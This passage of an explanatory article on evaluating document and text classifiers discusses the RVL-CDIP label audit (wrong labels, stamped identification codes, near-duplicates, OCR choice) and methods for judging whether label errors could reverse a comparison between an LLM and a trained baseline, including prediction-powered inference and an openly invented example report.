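| SigLIP, zero-shot | 56.2 | 61.4 | 61.3 | | 57.6 | 67.1 |
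| Jev, page image | 72.1 | 79.0 | 78.5 | | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Jev, text | 67.0 | 72.9 | 72.3 | | 66.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, text | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.8 | | 65.3 | |

The second column of scores excludes the 4,719 test pages that the review marked as wrong or unsure. The third restores 1,166 of them with new labels. "All repairs" also includes erasing the identification codes described below and, for the trained systems, retraining on corrected labels and pages without codes.

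Removing the mislabelled pages, which made up 12% of the test set, raised the zero-shot systems' scores by 3.1 to 6.8 points and the trained systems' scores by 2.3 to 4.1. The published accuracies imply that LayoutLMv3 had matched the recorded label on about 77% of the removed pages, BERT on 70% and the linear classifier on 58%, but Jev on only 20% to 23%. The removed pages accounted for nearly 7 points of LayoutLMv3's original 23-point lead over Jev with images.

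LayoutLMv3 gave the old, wrong label on 75.8% of the 1,166 relabelled pages and the corrected one on 15.7%. The linear classifier gave the old label on 56.8% and the corrected one on 34.6%. The old labels therefore exaggerated LayoutLMv3's advantage, as the formula for learnable errors predicts. Its lead over the linear classifier is about 4.7 points with the old labels and 3.4 with the new ones, excluding the other pages with wrong or uncertain labels. Retraining on corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy from 94.6% to 97.5%, so the model was capable of learning the better labels.

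Removing the near-duplicates lowered the trained systems' scores by 1.8 to 4.2 points. The scores of the zero-shot image systems and Jev changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points. Larson and Leach conclude from this that the remaining pages are no harder and that the trained systems had benefited from seeing copies.

The evidence for this is good for systems that use images but weaker for text-only systems. Llama 4 Maverick lost 2.3 points, Mistral 7B 2.6 and the small decision model Laya 3.9, although Larson and Leach had trained none of them on the collection. BERT lost 3.0. Removing near-duplicates also changed the mix of categories, because it deleted more than four-fifths of the specifications but hardly any file folders. Deleting the copies from the training set and retraining would have kept the test pages the same, but the audit did not do this.

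The trained systems still lead clearly after all the repairs. LayoutLMv3's lead over Jev with images shrank from 22.7 points to 16.4, and the linear classifier's from 16.8 to 10.2. LayoutLMv3 still has one advantage because its developers pretrained it on the tobacco archive, which includes the test pages. The zero-shot systems may have seen some of these public pages too, but their low scores make it unlikely that they had memorised many of the labels.

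Part of the remaining gap comes from annotation conventions that cannot be inferred from the category names. With the corrected labels, Llama 4 Maverick scored 72.8% with only the category names, 73.0% with dictionary definitions and 79.9% with definitions of what the categories contain in this collection (for example, "presentation" includes press releases). These last definitions also helped gpt-oss-20b by 6.5 points and Qwen 3 32B by 1.3, but Mistral 7B did worse with them. All four LLMs are small or more than a year old, so the audit does not measure the gap for current models.

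### Numbers stamped on the pages

During the lawsuits, the parties stamped an identification code on each page to keep track of it. Larson and Leach found at least one code on 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages. The codes have nothing to do with a page's content, but they differ between categories. For example, 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5.

To measure how well the codes predict a page's category, they trained a classifier on features such as a code's position, its format and the categories of the training pages with the nearest numbers. With no other information about the page, the classifier was right 69.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Jev was right only 67.0% of the time when given the full text of the page. A classifier trained only on the file names, which contain the same numbers, reached 68.8%. This may be because the companies kept similar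 documents in the same files and numbered them together, but no one can check this from the records.

Painting over the codes on the test pages lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.1 points, BERT's by 1.4 and LayoutLMv3's by 2.1. Seven classifiers that use only the page image lost 3.1 to 4.8 points. Donut, a published model that reads documents directly from the image, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. The zero-shot systems gained 0.3 to 1.8 points, except for Jev with images, which lost 0.6. That loss came entirely from file folders, where the code is often one of the few marks on the page. Erasing the codes therefore did not make most pages harder to classify. The trained systems recovered most of their losses when they were also trained on pages without codes.

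The trained systems used the codes mainly to reproduce doubtful labels. On the 3,553 test pages where the review could not settle on a single label, erasing the codes lowered the scores of BERT, LayoutLMv3 and two similar encoders by about 8 points. On all other pages, it lowered them by 0.8 to 1.4 points. If a page is labelled "letter" but does not look like one, a trained system can still infer from its code that the neighbouring pages are letters. A zero-shot system cannot learn this connection from the page.

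### The program that reads the page

BERT, the linear classifier and most of the LLMs in the audit need text, but RVL-CDIP contains only images, so each research team has to choose a text-recognition program. Of the 23 surveyed papers that used such a program, 19 name it, and only one compares several.

Larson and Leach trained the same classifiers on text from Tesseract, which is free, and from Amazon's commercial Textract. The accuracies (in %) on the original test labels were:

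| Classifier | Tesseract text | Textract text |
|---|---|---|
| Linear text classifier | 82.0 | 90.2 |
| BERT | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| LayoutLM, which also uses word positions | 89.4 | 93.5 |

BERT beats the linear classifier when both are given the same text. But the linear classifier on Textract text beats BERT on Tesseract text by 3.6 points, so someone who combined results from two papers could pick the wrong system. Switching between the two OCR programs changes scores by 4.1 to 8.3 points, much more than the 0.2 to 0.8 points between successive published versions of LayoutLM.

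The audit did not test how well the zero-shot systems handle text extracted by Tesseract. Giving a system the page image avoids text recognition, but the systems being compared then receive different inputs. With the corrected labels, Jev scored 6.2 points higher on images than on text, partly because its accuracy on handwritten pages rose from 3% to 49%.

### Why the effects cannot be added

For each trained system, one can add up the changes from the three repairs and compare the sum with the change when all three are made together. The figures are in percentage points, relative to the original test:

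| System | Labels corrected, retrained | Codes removed, retrained | Near-duplicates removed | Sum | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear text classifier | +4.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| BERT | +3.3 | −0.9 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| LayoutLMv3 | +2.7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +0.5 | +1.7 |

Together, the repairs raise BERT's score, even though their separate effects add up to a decrease. For all 13 systems that Larson and Leach retrained, the combined effect was 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than the sum of the separate effects.

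Most of the difference arises because wrong labels are more common among pages without a near-duplicate (13.1%) than among pages with one (9.4%). Removing the near-duplicates therefore raises the share of wrong labels in the test set, which lowers the scores. Correcting the labels removes this part of the loss. The codes also matter less after the correction, because the systems had used them mostly on pages with doubtful labels. The choice of text-recognition program has almost the same effect with either set of labels. For BERT, the difference is 5.9 points with the original labels and 5.8 with the corrected ones.

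Correcting a published accuracy therefore requires rescoring the system on the repaired data, and usually retraining it too, rather than subtracting a few points for each defect. Larson and Leach found no downloadable classifier for 26 of the 34 surveyed papers, so even rescoring those systems would require repeating the training.

### Documents from other sources

To see how the systems handle documents from outside the tobacco archive, the same group had earlier collected 1,002 pages from web searches and from DocumentCloud, a site that hosts government and legal records. The pages cover 12 of the 16 categories. Most are more recent than the archive, and many have never been on paper. They contain no identification codes and no copies of training pages. The accuracies (in %) were:

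| System | Trained on original labels | Trained on corrected labels | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, an image encoder | 71.2 | 86.9 | |
| Linear text classifier | 84.6 | 85.7 | |
| BERT | 86.6 | 91.7 | |
| LayoutLM | 91.0 | 96.7 | |
| LayoutLMv3 | 83.7 | 97.2 | |
| Linear classifier on text and SigLIP features | 89.8 | 97.3 | |
| SigLIP | | | 92.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | | | 93.1 |
| Jev, page image | | | 95.4 |
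| Jev, text | | | 84.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, text | | | 87.8 |

SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and Jev with images beat every system trained on the original labels, although all three had trailed LayoutLMv3 by more than 20 points on the original test. After retraining on corrected labels, the two LayoutLM models and the linear classifier that combines text with image features moved ahead again. Larson and colleagues had already found in their June 2026 study that training on corrected labels improved accuracy on these pages by 8.1 points on average.

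The size of the reversal depends on the mix of pages. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's 13.4-point gain came from the 176 handwritten pages. When trained on the original labels, it classified 16% to 31% of them correctly, depending on the training run, and 93% after retraining. Wrong training labels may have caused the low accuracy, because the review moved 1,772 pages from other categories to "handwritten". If every category counts equally, SigLIP only ties with LayoutLM trained on the original labels, at 92.8%, and SigLIP 2 scores lower, at 89.5%. Larson and Leach do not report this average for Jev with images.

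The auditors also labelled these pages by their own criteria, which favours systems retrained on labels corrected by the same criteria. They kept only clear examples of each category, which probably helps zero-shot systems, which receive only the category names. On a company's unfiltered documents, retraining could help less and zero-shot scores could be lower.

The collection-specific definitions raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by about 7 points on the corrected test but by only 0.5 on these pages. The other three LLMs did worse with the definitions than with the names alone. The definitions describe the RVL-CDIP archive's conventions, which other documents need not follow.

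### How typical the collection is

Many of RVL-CDIP's defects come from its origin in lawsuits. Lawyers needed the page numbers, companies reused the same forms for years, and nobody defined the categories for machine learning. A dataset built from written definitions and checked for duplicates should have fewer of these problems, though it could have others.

*Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) found that 11.7% of that dataset's labels were wrong and that 16.7% of its pages had several valid labels. This does little to show how common such defects are in benchmarks generally, because Tobacco3482 comes from the same tobacco archive as RVL-CDIP and two of the three auditors also wrote the RVL-CDIP audit.

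## Allowing for remaining errors and reporting the result

In two-sided review, people check every item where either system's output differs from the label. This catches most of the errors that affect a comparison, but reviewers also make mistakes, and some texts can be read in two ways. If some labels remain in doubt, a developer can still work out whether those labels could change the result.

### How many wrong labels would reverse the lead

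Correcting one wrong label can change the lead by at most two items, and with two classes it changes the lead only if the systems disagree on that item. If at most k labels are wrong, the worst case is that all k belong to items on which only the leading system matched the label. The leading system therefore stays ahead if its lead is larger than 2k items.

In the earlier example of 500 messages, only the LLM was right on 45 and only the baseline on 30. At worst, seven wrong labels would turn this into 38 to 37, and eight into 37 to 38. Errors in 1.6% of the labels could therefore reverse the LLM's 3-point lead. Suppose an expert blindly relabelled a random 200 of the messages and found 3 errors. The upper confidence limit on the error rate would be 4.3%, so up to 21 of the 500 labels could be wrong, and a reversal could not be ruled out. Relabelling the 75 discordant messages would show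 directly whether label errors change which classifier leads.

With more than two classes, a wrong label can also affect the comparison when both systems disagree with it but only one gave the true class. Correcting that label changes the difference between their numbers of correct answers by one.

Medical researchers use a similar count called the fragility index. *Fragility Measures For Typical Cases* (2022) defines it as the smallest number of outcomes that must change to reverse a result's statistical significance. Close rankings can depend on very few items. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two human votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare LLMs' answers.

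### Varying how often each system repeats wrong labels

The worst case is usually too pessimistic, because it assumes that every wrong label favours the same system. A sensitivity analysis recalculates the lead under several plausible assumptions instead. Let e be the share of wrong labels and r the share of them that a system repeats. With two classes,

true lead = measured lead + 2e × (r of the baseline − r of the LLM)

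For a measured lead of 3 points, this gives:

| Wrong labels | LLM repeats them 50 points more often | Both repeat them equally often | Baseline repeats them 50 points more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 4% | −1.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 6% | −3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

The truth probably lies towards the right of the table if the same annotators labelled the training and test sets, and towards the left if an LLM made the test labels. Labels that reviewers have already corrected suggest realistic values. On the pages that Larson and Leach relabelled, the shares for LayoutLMv3 and the linear classifier differed by 19 points.

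Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same problem, because they often score a new test against an imperfect older one. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found strong bias in comparisons of two tests only when one test's errors were correlated with those of the reference and the other's were not. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calculated how much such errors could have distorted the results for a Covid antigen test. In the study behind its US authorisation, the antigen test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. If PCR itself misses 10% of infections and never gives a false positive, the antigen test actually missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections. The higher figure applies if it also missed every infection that PCR missed.

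Simulations that flip labels at random cannot replace this analysis. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that a ranking of LLMs stayed stable across 1,000 such simulations, but warns that they do not rule out systematic bias. A simulation also has to give both systems the same wrong labels. According to *BigO(Bench)* (2025), drawing label errors separately for each system makes the gap between them look 1.8 to 3.0 times as variable as it is.

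The formula above applies only to accuracy. Recall on a rare class needs its own calculation, because wrong labels distort it more.

### Correcting cheap labels with a small gold sample

A developer may have 10,000 messages with silver labels, which are cheap and less reliable, often because an LLM made them, but only enough money for 500 gold labels from a careful human procedure. Silver labels alone can be badly misleading. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers several two-class systems that are right wherever the labelling model is right, and sometimes also where it is wrong. It proves that the model's labels rank these systems in exactly the reverse order, because each correct answer where the model is wrong counts as an error.

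Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how a small gold sample can measure and remove this bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to the difference between two systems tested on the same items:

1. Score both systems against all 10,000 silver labels. Suppose the LLM leads by 6.0 points.
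2. Draw 500 of these messages at random and have people label them without seeing the silver labels.
3. Compare the leads on these 500. Suppose the LLM leads by about 5.5 points (28 messages) with silver labels and about 1.5 points (8 messages) with gold ones. The correction is −20 messages, or −4.0 points.
4. Add the correction to the first result. The estimated lead is 6.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 points.

For the interval, each message has a value of +1, −1 or 0, as in the sample-size calculation. The correction for a message is its gold value minus its silver value. The standard error is then

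√(variance of the corrections / 500 + variance of the silver values / 10,000)

Suppose 15% of the messages are discordant and the correction comes from 10 labels that all moved in the baseline's favour. The two variances are about 0.078 and 0.146, so the standard error is 1.3 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6. The 500 gold labels alone would give −1.8 to 5.0, and the silver labels alone 5.3 to 6.7, a narrow interval around the wrong value. (The formula treats the gold and silver items as separate samples. Here the gold items are part of the silver set, so the true interval is slightly narrower.)

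The same correction could come from 15 labels that moved one way and 5 that moved the other. The interval would then be 2.0 ± 3.6, wider than with gold labels alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the silver labels:

lead = gold lead on the 500 + λ × (silver lead on the 10,000 − silver lead on the 500)

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the silver labels. When λ is chosen from the data, the estimate is essentially never less precise than one based on the gold labels alone.

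Gao and colleagues show that, if silver labels are plentiful, the share of gold labels that can be avoided is about the squared correlation between the gold and silver values. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. This would reduce the number of gold labels needed by about half in the case with 10 changed labels and by about a fifth in the case with 20. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of image classifiers this way in *AutoEval Done Right*, and the gain was equivalent to having about 50% more gold labels.

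Dorner and colleagues prove that when the labelling model is no more accurate than the system it judges, silver labels can at best double the effective number of gold labels, however many silver labels there are. Most of the apparent errors may then be the labelling model's own. In their experiments, the gain usually stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Their proof covers the accuracy of a single system, not a paired difference, so the factor of two is only a guide for comparisons.

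The correction has to be estimated from both systems' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLMs judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions, on which Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large's raw judgements put Gemma 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). When Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applied them to both, Gemma appeared 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate gold samples for the two models got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true 4.8. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and silver labels of such low quality are not worth correcting.

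### Repeated runs, new versions and failed answers

An LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time. Setting its temperature (how randomly it picks words) to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, because the calculations depended on which other requests the server was processing. *M-GATE* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy can change by a few points between runs, especially for reasoning models.

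The test should use the temperature planned for actual use, since changing the temperature can change the expected score. In an example by Miller that *GYROval* cites, lowering it from 1 to 0 raised the expected score on a true/false question from 2/3 to 3/4.

A developer can run the LLM five times on the test set and report the range of scores and the inconsistency rate, which *LLM4Trust* (2026) defines as the share of items for which the runs do not all give the same output. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that an LLM's repeated judgements of one item are strongly correlated, so five runs on 500 messages do not give 2,500 independent results. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole messages, each with all its runs. If the finished filter will call the LLM once per message, the relevant figure is the average score of single runs,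 not the score of the best run or a majority vote.

Trained baselines vary with the random seed too. Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya on 564 examples with two seeds and got accuracies of 78.7% and 80.9%. With all 2,818 examples, four seeds gave accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9%. An interval based on a single trained encoder does not include this variation.

Providers can also change the model behind a name. The developer should record the exact version, the date and all settings, and keep the raw answers. When the version changes, rerunning a fixed set of validation items shows how many labels have changed. A test result for the old version may not apply to the new one.

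Researchers should decide before the test how to score refusals and answers that match no class. The most useful rule is to handle them as the finished system will. If a threat filter will retry once and then let the message through, the test should also allow one retry and count a second failure as "harmless". Dropping failed answers is especially misleading in threat detection, because an LLM may refuse more often when a message is violent.

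### An example report

The following report compares two threat filters on messages that users have reported to moderators. All its figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test sample | A random 2,000 of the messages reported in October 2026; 400 are threats |
| Systems | A zero-shot LLM, fixed version, called on 10 November; a fine-tuned encoder |
| Label source | Two trained annotators per message and an adjudicator, using codebook version 1.3; none of them saw a system's output |
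| Agreement before adjudication | 93%; Cohen's kappa 0.78 |
| Review | Blind reviewers checked all 301 messages on which either system disagreed with the label, and changed 44 labels; they also checked a random 300 of the other 1,699, and changed 3 |
| Estimated error rate | About 3% before the review; 1.0% (0.2% to 2.9%) among the 1,399 messages not reviewed |
| Duplicates | 31 near-copies of test messages removed from the training set; no conversation on both sides; all training messages older than the test messages |
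| Contamination | Private messages, written after the LLM's release; labels never sent to the provider |
| Label budgets | LLM: 500 validation labels, 20 prompts; encoder: 4,000 training labels, the same 500 validation labels, 20 settings |
| Failed answers | 24 after one retry, counted as "harmless"; 15 of these messages were threats |
| Repeated runs | LLM, five runs: 91.8% to 92.2%, inconsistency rate 2.1%; encoder, five seeds: 88.5% to 89.4% |
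| Paired counts | Both right 1,710; only the LLM 130; only the encoder 70; both wrong 90 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% and 89.0%; the LLM leads by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 4.4), or 0.8 with the labels from before the review |
| Recall on threats | 85.0% and 79.0%; the LLM leads by 6.0 points (2.1 to 9.9) |
| Precision on threats | 77.3% and 69.9% |
| Disputed messages | 24 of the 200 discordant messages remained ambiguous; the LLM matched the recorded label on 15 and the encoder on 9 |

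If every disputed message is counted in the encoder's favour, the split of 130 to 70 becomes 115 to 85. The LLM still leads by 1.5 points, and McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.03. In the original split, 17 of the labels favouring the LLM would have to be wrong to remove the significance, and 31 to reverse the lead. Errors left in the unreviewed messages could affect recall and precision, but not the accuracy gap.

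The rule for failed answers also affects the results. Excluding the 24 messages with failed answers would raise the LLM's recall from 85.0% to 88.3%. Counting all 24 as wrong would reduce the LLM's lead in accuracy from 60 messages to 51.

Fiedler recommends saying which sources of randomness an interval covers. The intervals in the table cover only the choice of messages. The row on repeated runs covers the remaining randomness. It shows the LLM ahead by 2.4 to 3.7 points, depending on which runs one compares.

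### Judging someone else's comparison

The rows can also serve as questions about a published result. Khan and Misri answer most of them in their comparison of fine-tuned Laya with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same examples:

| Training examples | Laya's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 21.1 | 17.6 to 24.5 |
| 564 | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| 1,413 | 3.8 | 1.2 to 6.2 |
| 2,818 | 0.9 | −1.5 to 3.4 |

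A second LLM, from a different family than the one that wrote and labelled the items, disagreed with 37 of the 1,065 test labels. If these include all the wrong labels, label errors can account for a lead of at most 74 items, or 6.9 points. Laya's leads with 143 and 564 examples are larger than that. Label errors could account for its whole lead with 1,413 examples, even though the interval for that lead excludes zero. With 2,818 examples, there is no clear winner even if every label is right.

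The fully trained Laya was wrong on 39.9% of the disputed items and 12.2% of the others. The disputed items may have wrong labels, or they may be harder. A reader would need the TF-IDF classifier's error rate on the same 37 items to find out which system the doubtful labels favour. The limit of 6.9 points may also be too low, since two LLMs can share mistakes. The row on duplicates is also relevant here. Khan and Misri removed only exact copies, so near-copies from the same generator could have helped either trained system.

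Many papers report only the two accuracies and the number of items, but these are enough for a rough check of the lead. Suppose an LLM scores 91% and an encoder 89% on the same 1,000 items. If the LLM is right on every item the encoder gets right, then exactly one of them is right on 2% of the items, and the 95% confidence interval for the LLM's lead is about 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, that share is about 18% and the interval is about −0.6 to 4.6 points. In either case, correcting 11 wrong labels could put the encoder ahead.
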